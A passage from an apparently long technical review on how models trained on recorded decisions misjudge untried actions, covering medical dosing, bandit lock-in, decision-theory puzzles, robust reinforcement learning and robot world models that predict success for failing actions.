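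The evidence from real patients is weaker. On records of 19,287 people with sepsis, the standard model almost never recommended more than 500 millilitres of fluid in a four-hour period. The split model recommended such volumes more often, as the clinicians had, and guidelines recommend large volumes for critically ill patients. The split model's policy had an estimated value of 91.6, with a standard error of 2.1, on a scale where 100 means that every patient survives for 48 hours. The clinicians' value was 90.3, so the difference could easily be chance. The estimate came from reweighting past outcomes, which reduced the test set of about 2,900 patients to an effective sample of only 178.

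In *An Investigation of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Factorisable Action Spaces*, Beeson, Ireland and Montana (2024) tested a similar method on simulated tasks with many more actions. The method averages the parts instead of adding them. They argue that splitting actions improves coverage, because a combination missing from the data may consist entirely of familiar parts. For example, if a robot has three joints with two settings each, two recorded actions can include every setting but only two of the eight combinations. By Dong and Ma's reasoning, though, familiar parts aren't always enough. If the joints always switch together in the data, an additive model can't separate their effects.

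In one maze, the agent controlled 15 on-off actuators, giving 32,768 possible actions. Beeson and colleagues found that as the dataset shrank, performance fell less with the split version than with one that treated every combination as a separate action, especially at 250 recorded steps or fewer. The split version also trained in 4 minutes instead of 34. Both versions lowered the estimates for actions missing from the data. Without any such safeguard, splitting the actions did no better in the maze than random policies. They also warn that the split would probably fail for drugs that interact strongly.

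### A known case plus a familiar difference

An input outside the range of the data can sometimes be rewritten as an unseen combination of familiar parts. *Learning to Extrapolate* does this by splitting a new input x into a training example x′, called the anchor, and the difference Δ = x − x′. If the training inputs run from 20 to 40, the input 50 is outside their range, but it equals 35 + 15. The data contain the value 35 and pairs of examples that are 15 apart, so only the combination of that anchor and that difference is new.

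During training, the model learns to predict each example's outcome from another example and the difference between the two. The prediction is a sum of p products, each multiplying a function of the difference by a function of the anchor:

f₁(Δ)g₁(x′) + … + f_p(Δ)g_p(x′)

Neural networks learn the functions that are multiplied together in each term of the sum. A sine wave needs only two terms, because sin(x′ + Δ) = cos Δ · sin x′ + sin Δ · cos x′. A sum g + h also fits this form, since it equals g · 1 + 1 · h.

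The method has a guarantee under three conditions. The true function must be a sum of p such products. The data must cover three blocks of a two-by-two grid of anchors and differences, so that only the fourth is missing, as in the hospital table. Within the block where both are most familiar, the factors must vary enough to tell the p products apart. If the training error is also small enough, the error on new inputs is at most the training error multiplied by

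κ²(1 + 64M⁴/σ⁴)

κ measures how unevenly the data cover the blocks, M is the largest size the true output can have, and σ² measures how much the factors vary. When all three equal 1, the multiplier is 65.

*Learning to Extrapolate* tested the method on simulated robots, using demonstrations from an expert policy. In three of the tasks, the new goals lay outside the region the demonstrations covered. In the slider task, a robot had to strike a ball so it rolled to a target, and the ball's mass was 5 to 15 units instead of the 60 to 130 seen in training. The table gives the average error on these new cases.

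| Task | Linear model | Ordinary network | Anchor and difference | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 0.007 | 0.036 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| Push an object | 0.258 | 0.258 | 0.020 | 0.012 |
| Strike a ball with a slider | 0.609 | 0.469 | 0.149 | 0.105 |
| Move a ball with a robot hand | 0.337 | 0.331 | 0.147 | 0.035 |

A linear model did just as well on the easiest task. On the pushing task, a network that received the anchor and difference but didn't use products had an error of 0.159, so most of the improvement came from the products.

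The method did much worse on a polynomial than on repeating functions. It also worked only as far beyond the training range as that range is wide. With training inputs from 20 to 40, the largest difference between inputs in the training data is 20, so the model can't extrapolate past 60. The inputs must also be represented so that subtracting one from another gives a meaningful difference.

The method would not help at (2, −2). When one patient is sicker than another, the doctors have usually given the sicker patient a higher dose, so differences between patients follow the same pattern as the patients themselves. Going from an average patient to (2, −2) changes severity minus dose by 4, which is about nine times the standard deviation of the difference in that quantity between two recorded patients.

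### Symmetry and the right features

Sometimes a designer knows a rule in advance and can build it into the model. A convolutional network applies the same pattern detectors across an image, so it can recognise a pattern in a position where it never appeared in training. Other networks handle objects in new orientations because the designer specified how the answer should change when the object turns. The ReLU networks in Xu and colleagues' experiments similarly extrapolated linear functions well because they continued in a straight line, as the true function did.

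Built-in rules can also be wrong. *Learning to Extrapolate* tested models on a repeating wave that also grew in height. A model with a built-in symmetry failed outside the training range because the wave didn't have that symmetry, while the anchor-and-difference method succeeded.

Aguilar and colleagues show how much extrapolation depends on choosing the right rule. They compared x² with the exponential function 4^(x−1). The models trained on noisy data between x = 1 and x = 2, then made predictions between 2 and 10. The two functions both equal 1 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 2, and they stay close in between. But at x = 10, x² is 100 and the exponential is 262,144.

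Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of both x and the outcome assumes a power law (a fixed power of x). This method had an error of 3.2 percent when the true function was x² and 99.8 percent when it was exponential. Fitting the line to x and the logarithm of the outcome assumes exponential growth. That gave an error of 12.8 percent when the true function was exponential and more than 9,999 percent when it was x².

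The right features are not always enough either. TabPFN, the model already trained to make predictions from tables, extrapolated the sine function with an error of 0.1 percent when it received sine and cosine columns. On x², its error was 85 percent even with the correct logarithms, while the straight-line fit continued the trend. Aguilar and colleagues explain that sine and cosine map every new input back into the range seen in training, but logarithms keep growing with the input, and TabPFN's predictions stay within the range of its training outcomes.

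### Does scale help?

Larger models trained on more data might learn such rules without anyone building them in. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) tested this with image networks that had to identify two properties of each picture, such as colour and shape. The training pictures included every colour and every shape but only some of the combinations.

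When each property had three possible values and each value appeared in two combinations, networks trained from scratch were almost always right on familiar combinations, but their accuracy at recognising handwritten digits fell by about 78 percent on new ones. In another test, each value appeared in only one combination, and accuracy on new combinations still fell by 60 to 80 percent when the training set was made four times larger. This is unsurprising because if every red object is a square and every square is red, adding more red squares can't help the network distinguish colour from shape.

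Adding new combinations helped much more. Accuracy on unseen combinations was close to chance when training covered less than about 10 percent of possible combinations, 60 to 80 percent at moderate coverage, and above 90 percent on most datasets at the highest coverage. Performance also improved when Uselis and colleagues increased the number of possible values without enlarging the dataset. These figures are somewhat inflated, because they used the test combinations to choose the best version of each network.

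As coverage increased, the networks' internal representations became closer to additive. The representation of a red square was close to one list of numbers for "red" plus another for "square". Uselis and colleagues prove that if this structure is exact and the lists are sufficiently distinct, two combinations per value are enough to classify all the rest. With ten colours and ten shapes, that is 20 combinations out of 100. As in the dose example, those combinations would also have to link all the values together.

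They then tested large models already trained on other images, including CLIP, trained on captioned pictures, and DINOv2, trained on pictures alone. When the researchers assumed that the representations were additive and estimated the lists from two combinations per value, the best model was right more than 90 percent of the time on at least one property in every dataset. CLIP did best on colour and DINOv2 on shape, but neither generalised perfectly. In a second test, they trained a small classifier to predict the properties from each model's representations. All the pretrained models beat a network trained from scratch, and all improved as the classifier's training examples covered more combinations.

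Earlier results for language models were also mixed. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a 2022 study by Qiu and colleagues, who tested models on translating sentences with new combinations of words or structures into a formal language. When they fine-tuned the models on examples of the task, larger models did no better than smaller ones and sometimes did worse. When they put the examples in the prompt instead, larger models did better, but smaller fine-tuned models still beat them. Those models are several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of how today's largest models would do.

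Uselis and colleagues found that most pairings of nouns and adjectives never occur even in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images. A small set of records from another hospital with different dosing habits could give the hospital more useful combinations than a million more of its own records, as long as patients at both hospitals respond to the drug in the same way.

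## Does generalising from typical cases favour the actions already chosen?

People rarely choose actions at random. A doctor gives a drug because it seems likely to help, an operator changes a setting because a machine has failed, and a company drops a product because early sales were poor. These reasons affect which results the records contain, so a model can fit the records well and still misjudge what would have happened under a different choice. Such a model can make past choices look best, but it can also make them look harmful or make every action look much the same.

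A ranking effect places the actions people usually took above alternatives that are just as good or better. A level effect pulls the estimates for actions that people rarely or never took towards the results of the usual actions, so the differences between the two groups look too small. Suppose the usual action has a value of 10 and the model estimates this correctly. If the model estimates 5 for an alternative with a true value of 12, that is a ranking effect, and a greedy rule, which picks the action with the highest estimate, will choose the usual action. If it estimates 9 for an alternative with a true value of 4, that is a level effect. The order is still right, but the estimated gap is 1 instead of 6, so a small further error could lead the rule to pick the worse action.

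### How different actions come to look alike

Suppose a dataset has 990 records of the usual action, which pays 10, and 10 records of an alternative that pays 4. An analyst fits a baseline for the usual action and a difference w for the alternative, adding a penalty of 10w² to the total squared error to discourage large values of w. The best fit is then w ≈ −3 instead of −6, which gives the alternative an estimate of about 7. With 500 records of each action, the same penalty would give an estimate of 4.1. With no records of the alternative, w would be 0 and the estimate would be 10.

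The penalty makes bad alternatives look better and good ones look worse, so it does not favour the usual action. For example, an alternative that paid 16 would get an estimate of about 13.

*Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning* (2017) shows that a single model can make very little use of the treatment when it is just another input. On data from a study on reducing transphobia, a forest of 100,000 decision trees very rarely used the treatment to split the cases, and a tree that never does so predicts no effect. People's other characteristics predicted the outcome well, while the treatment predicted it only weakly. In the paper's analysis of voters, however, a single model of this kind gave almost the same results as more elaborate methods.

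According to *Variable importance measures for heterogeneous treatment effects* (2022), poor overlap makes the problem worse because a penalty chosen to suit the whole population can pull the estimated effect towards zero. Some networks share parameters between treatments to make better use of scarce data. *Hybrid Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2025) argues that this simplifies the problem only when the treatment's effect is small, and reports that such methods did poorly on its benchmarks.

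A penalty can also make a model predict a difference that doesn't exist. In the example where dose always equals severity, the smallest weights that fit the data attribute half the combined effect to dose, even if dose has no effect. *Bayesian regression tree models for causal inference* (2017) calls this problem "regularization-induced confounding". It recommends estimating each person's probability of treatment and adding it as a model input. This reduces the bias but can't supply outcomes for combinations that never occurred.

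The low risk that the pneumonia model gave patients with asthma is also a level effect, because the model would have applied the good results of intensive care to patients treated at home. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues revisited one of the original datasets, with 14,199 patients, of whom about 11 percent died. They fitted a model that adds up a separate curve for each of 46 patient characteristics, plus terms for ten pairs of them. It predicted deaths slightly better than logistic regression or a random forest, but it contained the same asthma pattern. Measuring accuracy on new patients did not reveal the problem, because those patients had received the same kind of care.

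The original team in the 1990s found the pattern in a set of simple rules and inferred that their neural network must have learned it too. They knew several ways to correct it, but they rejected the network because they couldn't tell what similar patterns it might contain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier and more aggressive care also explains why their model gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. An expert can delete such a term from the model or redraw its curve. But without the asthma term, the model would give asthma patients the same risk as anyone else with the same readings, and their risk without hospital care is much higher. Choosing a realistic value for the term requires medical knowledge that isn't in the records.

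### When people know something the model doesn't

Skill is a common source of ranking effects. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a game with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows where the prize is and so always opens the right box. The records include which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew.

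Let θ be the location of the prize and a the box opened. In the records, the probability of finding the prize is

Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) · P(θ | a) = 1

for both boxes, because the expert's choice reveals the location. If someone without the expert's knowledge opens a box, the choice reveals nothing, and the probability is

Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) · P(θ) = 1/2

If the expert picked the right box 80 percent of the time, the first figure would be 0.8 and the second would still be 0.5.

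Both boxes look equally good here, so their ranking doesn't change. The ranking can change when knowledge matters more for one action than for another. Suppose an operation raises a health score by 10 in half of patients and lowers it by 10 in the rest, while a drug raises it by 4 in everyone. Surgeons can tell who will benefit from the operation, but don't record it. They operate on those patients and give the others the drug, so the records show an average gain of 10 for the operation and 4 for the drug. A greedy rule based on these averages would operate on everyone, for an average gain of 0, compared with 7 under the surgeons' choices and 4 if everyone got the drug.

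Ortega and colleagues mainly study sequence models, which learn to continue a record of actions and observations and can then choose actions themselves. If such a model opens box 1 at random, its probability that the prize is there rises from 1/2 to 1, because in its training data only someone who knew the prize was there would have opened it. They call this a self-delusion and treat it as separate from confounding in observational data, because it arises when a model acts and then uses its own action as evidence. But a rule that ranks actions by the experts' recorded results makes a closely related mistake, since it also uses P(θ | a) where it should use P(θ).

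They show that the delusion disappears if the model treats its own past actions as set from outside. It then learns from what it finds in the box but not from having opened it:

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

where o is the observed result. One way to act on these beliefs is to draw a possible location at random according to its current probability and do what the expert would do if the prize were there. Calculating the correction requires knowing which hidden factors influenced the expert's choices.

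Asking the model for an action that goes with a good outcome doesn't avoid the problem. In the surgical records, every patient who gained 10 points had the operation, so a model asked which action goes with a gain of 10 would always output "operate". Ortega and colleagues make the same point about planners that choose a goal and then look up the actions that usually accompany it.

If the records include what the expert knew, the prediction is the same whether an action is observed or set. Rich observations can be enough without an explicit record, as when a scan shows what the surgeon saw, but often they are not. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) gives the example of airline staff who set fares using knowledge of seasons and events that is missing from the data. If they raise fares before a festival, high fares will coincide with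 full planes, and a model might predict that raising fares attracts passengers.

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes methods for learning from experts who see context hidden from the learner, but several of these methods need an expert to consult during training or a simulator to practise in. Learned simulators can have a related bias, towards predicting success, if most of their training data come from skilled operators.

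### When people change course only in trouble

An alternative to the usual action can look bad because of when people tried it. Suppose a machine normally runs on setting A, which yields 10 an hour. Setting B would normally yield 12, but operators switch to it only during faults, when it yields −100. If the records don't mention faults, a model will estimate 10 for A and −100 for B, and a greedy rule will never choose B. B's average would exceed A's only if operators ran B for more than 55 normal hours for every hour of faults.

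Recording the faults doesn't solve the problem by itself. The data would then cover normal hours on A and faulty hours on B, but not faulty hours on A or normal hours on B. An additive model has to divide the difference of −110 between the fault and the setting, and any division fits the data. The division with the smallest weights assigns −55 to each, so the estimate for B in a normal hour is −45.

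Data from a few faulty hours on A would help much more. If A returned −102 in those hours, B would be better by 2 during faults. If the setting has the same effect in normal hours, the model would correctly estimate 12 for B. This assumes the fault caused the loss. If switching to B had caused the loss, the estimate of −100 would be a useful warning.

Philosophers discuss a similar case called the cosmic ray problem. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an agent that will take the best action only if cosmic rays disrupt its hardware. Evidential decision theory rates an action by the results to expect given that the agent takes it, while causal decision theory rates it by the results of setting the action from outside. If this agent takes the best action, its hardware has probably been damaged, so the action looks bad and evidential reasoning may favour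 a worse one.

A comment on *Dutch-Booking CDT*, an online post about decision theory, gives a numerical example. Going left is worth 0, going right is worth −10, and a cosmic ray hit subtracts 1,000. If the agent goes right only when hit, the expected value given that it goes right is −1,010, though setting the action to "right" would give −10. Ranking the actions by conditional value still gives the correct order, because going right is worse even without a hit. If going right were worth 10, its conditional value would be −990 and the order would be wrong, as it is for setting B.

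The size of the error depends on how often the agent goes right for reasons other than a cosmic ray. In a reply to the comment, the post's author suggests a one-in-a-million chance of a cosmic ray hit and a one-in-a-billion chance of a random exploratory move. If every hit sends the agent right, cosmic rays account for 99.9 percent of right turns and the conditional value is about −1,009. If the agent also went right at random once in a thousand decisions, cosmic rays would account for 0.1 percent of right turns and the conditional value would be about −11.

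*Dutch-Booking CDT* argues that the two kinds of expectation shouldn't differ, because if they differ for an action with a real chance of happening, someone can offer the agent a series of bets that it will accept and lose money on. The possible loss shrinks as the action becomes less likely, so the argument is weakest for very rare actions. Another reader objects that the problem is in the agent's model of the world, not the rule that uses it. The factory owner doesn't have to settle this dispute to see that the fault shouldn't count against B, since it came before the switch to B and would have happened anyway.

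### When nobody retries a rejected action

A low estimate can persist because it stops people from collecting the data that would correct it. Researchers study this in bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among actions and sees the reward only for the one it takes. Suppose two treatments succeed in 70 and 50 percent of patients, and each has been tried on one patient. There is a 15 percent chance (0.3 × 0.5) that the better one failed and the worse one succeeded. A greedy rule that compares averages will then give the worse treatment forever, because the better treatment's average stays at zero and the worse one's can never fall that low.

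Overestimates of an action tend to get corrected more than underestimates, because an action that looks too good gets more trials. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that this makes each action's average recorded result too low in expectation. Their proof covers procedures that are more likely to try an action again after good results, as long as the past results of an action that isn't chosen don't affect which other action is chosen instead.

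They work out a small example in which two treatments get one patient each, and a third patient gets whichever did better, with ties going to the first treatment. If the success rates are μ₁ and μ₂, the bias in the first treatment's average is

−½ μ₁(1 − μ₁)μ₂

If the two treatments have success rates of 0.7 and 0.5, the better treatment's average is too low by 0.053 and the worse one's by 0.038. In a simulation with more rounds, the bias in the best option's average levelled off under the greedy rule instead of disappearing.

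This result applies to a fixed action at a fixed time. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) shows that stopping a trial when results look good, or reporting only the action that looks best, pushes the bias upwards, so the average reported for a winning treatment can be too high.

Generalising from one action to another can break the lock-in or cause it. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, study a greedy learner that is given the possible forms of the rewards and always fits the one that best matches its data. If it is given that the success rates of two treatments add up to 120 percent, and it finds that the one it is using succeeds 50 percent of the time, it can calculate that the other succeeds 70 percent of the time and switch without retrying it.

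The learner can get stuck if there is a "decoy", a false model of the rewards that makes a worse action look best and correctly predicts that action's results. Suppose a seller believes that sales at price p will be 20 − 2p. The seller therefore charges 5 to maximise revenue and expects to sell 10 units. If true sales are 15 − p, the seller does sell 10 units and earns 50, as predicted, but would earn 56.25 at a price of 7.5. Sales at a price of 5 can't reveal the mistake, because both formulas give 10 units at that price.

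Slivkins and colleagues prove that when the true form is among a finite set of candidates, decoys determine whether the greedy rule works. If there is no decoy, the total reward lost grows only logarithmically with time. If there is one, some starting data give the learner a chance, possibly a very small one, of getting stuck forever. They find that almost all problems with linear rewards have decoys when the situation never changes. When situations vary enough and rewards are linear in the features of each situation, the greedy rule succeeds, partly because an action that looks bad in one situation may look good in another, so the learner tries it and gets new data about it.

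Lock-in also does less harm when there are many good options. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (2020) proves that for rewards of 0 or 1, greedy choice is close to optimal when the number of options is about the square root of the number of rounds, such as 100 options over 10,000 rounds. Greedy choice may still abandon good options after bad luck, but others remain.

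*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines a related concept in economics for situations with several decision makers. In a self-confirming equilibrium, everyone acts sensibly given their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that actually happens. But beliefs about what would follow from other actions can stay wrong indefinitely. A shopkeeper who never offers credit because she expects customers not to repay will never see evidence against that belief.

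Occasional experiments usually help, but not if experimenting changes the result. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, another post on decision theory, describes a bridge guarded by a troll that punishes only exploratory crossings. A learner that starts out expecting a bad result crosses only as an experiment and is punished each time, while one that expects a good result crosses safely and keeps crossing.

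Language models that act as agents can show similar habits. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) found that Gemma 2 models given ten options tried only about a quarter of the options when they did not write out their reasoning. The models also tended to repeat whichever action appeared most often in their input, even when its rewards were low. This habit can favour past choices even if the model's reward estimates are correct. Training on rewards doesn't necessarily help. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), agents trained on bandit problems were more likely than the original model to stop choosing the best option permanently. Newer models have since overtaken those used in both experiments.

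### When the sickest patients get the treatment

The reasons for past choices can also make those choices look bad. People who visit a doctor are more likely to be ill than people who don't, but, as *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) points out, avoiding doctors doesn't make anyone healthier. Likewise, a model of treatments can underrate a drug that doctors reserve for their sickest patients.

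Suppose a drug halves the risk of death, from 4 to 2 percent in mild cases and from 40 to 20 percent in severe ones. A hospital sees 1,000 patients of each kind and gives the drug to 100 of the mild cases and 900 of the severe ones.

| | Mild cases | Severe cases | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 100 | 900 | 2 + 180 = 182 | 18.2% |
| No drug | 900 | 100 | 36 + 40 = 76 | 7.6% |

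If the records don't include severity, the drug seems to more than double the risk of death. A rule based on this comparison would withhold the drug from everyone, and the hospital's death rate would rise from 12.9 to 22 percent. Giving it to everyone would lower the rate to 11 percent. If the records include severity, the adjustment formula recovers both the 22 and 11 percent figures, because the data contain treated and untreated patients at each level of severity.

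The same kind of error made B look bad in the factory, where operators used it in bad conditions. But operators rarely used B, while the drug is doctors' usual choice for severe cases. The direction of the error therefore depends on the conditions in which people chose the action, not on whether it was their usual choice. Adjusting for a rough measure of severity may remove only part of the bias, since doctors also respond to signs it misses.

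### Training that pushes rejected actions down

A training method can itself distort the estimates for actions not chosen, even when the learner has been able to try them. Korkmaz (2026), in *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*, examines robust training, which aims to stop small changes in the input from changing the action an agent picks. It adds a penalty to the usual loss. For each state s, let a* be the action with the highest estimate. The method considers every input ŝ within a small distance ε of s and every other action a, and adds up the largest value of

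Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)

across states. The penalty falls when the estimate for a* rises or when the estimate for its closest rival drops, whether or not the new estimates are accurate.

Korkmaz constructs a case in which this changes the order of the actions below the best one. Suppose the true values of three actions are 1, 0.20 and 0.16. The penalty falls if the model raises the parameters behind the first and third values by 20 percent and lowers those behind the second by 20 percent. The estimates become 1.20, 0.16 and 0.192. The best action still ranks first, but its estimate is too high and the other two have swapped places.

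Korkmaz tested for this in agents trained on three Atari games. The test forced each agent to take its second-ranked or last-ranked action in a randomly chosen share of game states. If the agent's ranking is right, taking the last-ranked action should reduce performance more than taking the second-ranked one. The table gives the loss in performance averaged over all shares, from none of the states to all of them, where 0 means no loss and 1 means a fall to the lowest possible score.

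| Game | Standard, second-ranked | Standard, lowest-ranked | Robust, second-ranked | Robust, lowest-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.191 | 0.398 | 0.449 | 0.311 |
| RoadRunner | 0.247 | 0.393 | 0.414 | 0.345 |
| Freeway | 0.302 | 0.311 | 0.351 | 0.241 |

For the robust agents, taking the second-ranked action lowered the score more than taking the lowest-ranked one in all three games. The standard agents ranked these two actions correctly, though in Freeway the difference was within the margin of error. The robust agents also estimated higher values for their chosen actions than the standard agents did, but scored about the same in normal play, which suggests that their estimates were too high.

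Korkmaz concludes that robust training gives essentially random values to the actions not chosen. The errors seem more systematic than that, since a random ranking would not put the two actions in the wrong order every time. The test also measures the effect of many forced actions in one game, whereas Q(s,a) is the value of a single departure followed by the agent's usual play. The finding still matters to anyone who uses the estimates to predict what would happen under another action, or to choose a fallback when the best action is unavailable. An agent's score in normal play depends only on its top choice, so a good score doesn't show that the rest of its ranking is right.

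The standard agents learned by playing the games, so they could try other actions and see what happened. A model trained on a fixed dataset can't do that, so these agents' results don't show that ordinary training gives reliable counterfactual estimates in general.

### What determines the direction

For errors that come from people's reasons for acting, the direction follows from a comparison of two probabilities. Let u stand for circumstances that were already in place before the action and that the model can't see. The recorded average for action a differs from the result of setting it by

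E[Y | a] − E[Y | do(a)] = Σ_u E[Y | a, u] · (P(u | a) − P(u))

The difference is positive if people tended to take the action in circumstances where it does well, and negative if they tended to take it where it does badly. For the operation, it is 10 × (1 − ½) − 10 × (0 − ½) = 10. For setting B, it is about −112 if faults occur in one hour in a thousand. The ranking shifts in favour of past choices only if the difference is larger for them than for the alternatives, by enough to change the order.

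The difference is zero when the choice of action doesn't depend on u, as in a randomised trial. Otherwise, the analyst can correct for this dependence by recording u, if the data include each action in each kind of circumstance. Lock-in can occur even without hidden circumstances, when early results were unlucky, later choices depend on them, and nothing learned from other actions corrects the mistake. A dataset that someone else collected with a greedy rule has the same problem.

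Several of these errors can affect the same estimate. If doctors first try a new drug on their sickest patients, it will look harmful, and if they then stop using it, no further results will correct that impression. A single model fitted to all the hospital's treatments may pull the drug's low estimate towards the average, because so few patients received it. Whether the drug ranks above or below the usual treatment depends on the strength of each effect. An action with no records can also rank highest, because a rule that picks the highest of many uncertain estimates tends to pick one that is too high.

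## Do learned simulators predict success for actions that would fail?

In 2026 several groups tested robot world models on actions that people would normally avoid, and many of the models predicted success for actions that failed. The groups carried out the actions in a physics simulator or on a real arm and compared the results with the predictions. Researchers can't run a similar test on very ill patients, because nobody can withhold treatment just to check a model's estimate.

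### From commands to an imagined run

A robot world model takes one or more camera images and a short sequence of motor commands, and generates a video of what should follow. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes one called Prophet. Each command has seven numbers per robot hand: three for the change in position, three for rotation and one for how far the gripper is open. The last frame of each short clip goes to the policy, which outputs the next commands, and back to Prophet as the starting image for the next clip, so a whole task can run without a robot. A separate model then scores the finished video for success.

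Developers use these imagined runs to rank policies and to train them. To rank policies, they run each one many times in the world model and compare success rates. Real tests are slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a project that needed 100 hours of human work for 2,500 runs. The paper compares seven video world models and finds that a model's agreement with real results depended mainly on how faithfully it followed the actions over long runs, and less on how realistic its frames looked.

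To train a policy, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GroundedDream*, generate a group of runs from the same starting image and give run i the score

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄) / σ

Here Rᵢ is the run's reward, and R̄ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes the actions in runs with positive scores more likely. If four of eight runs succeed, the successes score about 0.94 and the failures about −0.94. If the world model wrongly predicts success for one of the failures, training reinforces that run's actions. If it predicts success for all eight, every score is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

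### Why ordinary scenes rarely come with bad actions

Most robot data come from people demonstrating a task correctly. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *MiraBench* that failures in these datasets are sparse, filtered out or absent. A dataset may therefore contain thousands of videos of a gripper closing around a cup but none in which it stops just short of the cup and closes on air, even though the scene and each movement are ordinary.

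Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, prove that such data don't force a model to use the action at all. Suppose each scene x appears with only one action, π(x). For any predictor f(x, a), the predictor

h(x) = f(x, π(x))

ignores the action and fits the recorded outcomes equally well. The hospital where dose always equals severity has the same problem. The proof doesn't show that a trained network will ignore the action, because it may carry over what it learned from related scenes.

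Pairing a successful action with a failing one in the same scene penalizes a predictor that ignores the action, because it must give both the same probability of success. Under the usual log loss, its best choice is 1/2, for a total loss of 2 log 2, or about 1.39, per pair. A predictor that uses the action can bring that loss close to zero.

Yang and colleagues suggest that a world model trained mostly on successes combines a strong expectation from the scene with weak evidence from the action:

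p(video | scene, action) ∝ p_prior(video | scene) × p_residual(video | scene, action)

Suppose the scene alone makes success 99 times as likely as failure, and a bad action divides those odds by 10. The model would still predict success with odds of 9.9 to 1, or a probability of 91 percent. This would be a level effect, in which the results of usual actions raise the estimate for an unusual one.

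### Spoiling a successful demonstration

Yang and colleagues tested 12 configurations of world models by altering the commands from successful demonstrations. They weakened the grip, released the object early, opened the gripper too soon while carrying, shook the arms, tilted the wrists or made the arm overshoot. A vision-language model then compared seven late frames from the normal and altered predictions. If the object was in much the same place or state in most of those frames, the altered prediction counted as a false success. A model with no false successes gets a "failure preservation" score of 100.

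Failure preservation scores ranged from 12.8 to 87.2. Further training on successful demonstrations raised the smaller version of DreamDojo's completion rate on normal tasks from 14 to 92 percent, but its failure preservation score fell from 48.7 to 23.1. The larger version also rose to 92 percent on normal tasks, while its score was 12.8 both before and after. The best score came from Wan 2.1, a general video model with no robot training. It received the altered actions as text, such as an instruction to lift an apple with only 0.1 newton of grip force, which is a much stronger hint that the action will fail than a change in motor commands.

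*DreamTrue* (Li, Li et al., 2026) describes a typical error of this kind, in which the gripper misses an object but the object rises with it anyway. Each frame can look realistic, so a measure of image quality may not detect the mistake.

MiraBench probably counts some correct predictions as errors, because it assumes that every altered action fails. Xu and colleagues applied the same six kinds of change at several strengths and ran the altered sequences in a physics simulator, where 1,196 of 1,680 still succeeded. Weakening the grip caused no failures in 56 attempts at strength 0.4 and 40 failures in 56 at strength 0.6. The robots and tasks differed from MiraBench's, but a predicted success after a moderately weakened grip could well be correct. The score can also be too high for a model whose predictions are erratic, because any large difference between its two videos raises the score.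 That may explain part of DreamDojo's higher score before the extra training.

### Lower predictions and better discrimination

Xu and colleagues recorded what each altered action did, so they could test predictions against outcomes. Their main model, Cosmos Policy, is a single network that outputs actions, future images and a value predicting how well the task will go. They define optimism as the share of failing sequences with a predicted value above 0.5.

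On one set of simulated tasks, after ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave values above 0.5 to 79.55 percent of the altered sequences that failed (its optimism) but to only 69 percent of those that succeeded. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher value than a randomly chosen failure, was 0.495, about the same as chance (0.5).

The repair, CureWM, trains the model further on altered demonstrations with their true outcomes. Each altered sequence matches the original up to a chosen moment and then diverges. These sequences added 242 failures and 580 successes to the training set, and the network and its loss stayed the same. Optimism fell to 30.17 percent and AUROC rose to 0.743. The share of successful sequences with values of 0.5 or less also rose, from 31 to 38 percent.

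Subtracting the same amount from every prediction would make a model less optimistic without improving its ability to distinguish good actions from bad ones. On another set of longer tasks, optimism was only 2.51 percent even before the repair, but the model also gave low values to about 99 percent of the successful sequences, and its AUROC was close to 0.5.

The same distinction appears when Xu and colleagues compare two sources of failures. They added either 140 failures from the robot's own policy or 140 from altered demonstrations to the training data, matched the number of failures per task, and kept the other data and the number of training steps the same.

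| Training data | Average value, successes | Average value, failures | Gap | Optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.597 | 0.594 | 0.003 | 79.3% |
| With the policy's own failures | 0.559 | 0.545 | 0.014 | 66.9% |
| With failures from altered demonstrations | 0.587 | 0.463 | 0.124 | 46.9% |

The policy's own failures lowered the averages for successful and failing actions by similar amounts, while the altered demonstrations mainly lowered the average for failing actions. This supports the argument for pairing different actions with the same scene. However, the test favours the altered demonstrations because it used the same kinds of failure. The policy's own failures also differed from those in the altered demonstrations in type and timing.

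Accurate outcome labels also mattered. In another version, Xu and colleagues labelled every altered sequence as a failure, including the 580 that succeeded. Optimism on the training failures fell to 10.3 percent, lower than with correct labels, but the average value for successful actions also dropped, to 0.147. On new sequences, the gap between successes and failures was 0.103, compared with 0.282 with correct labels.

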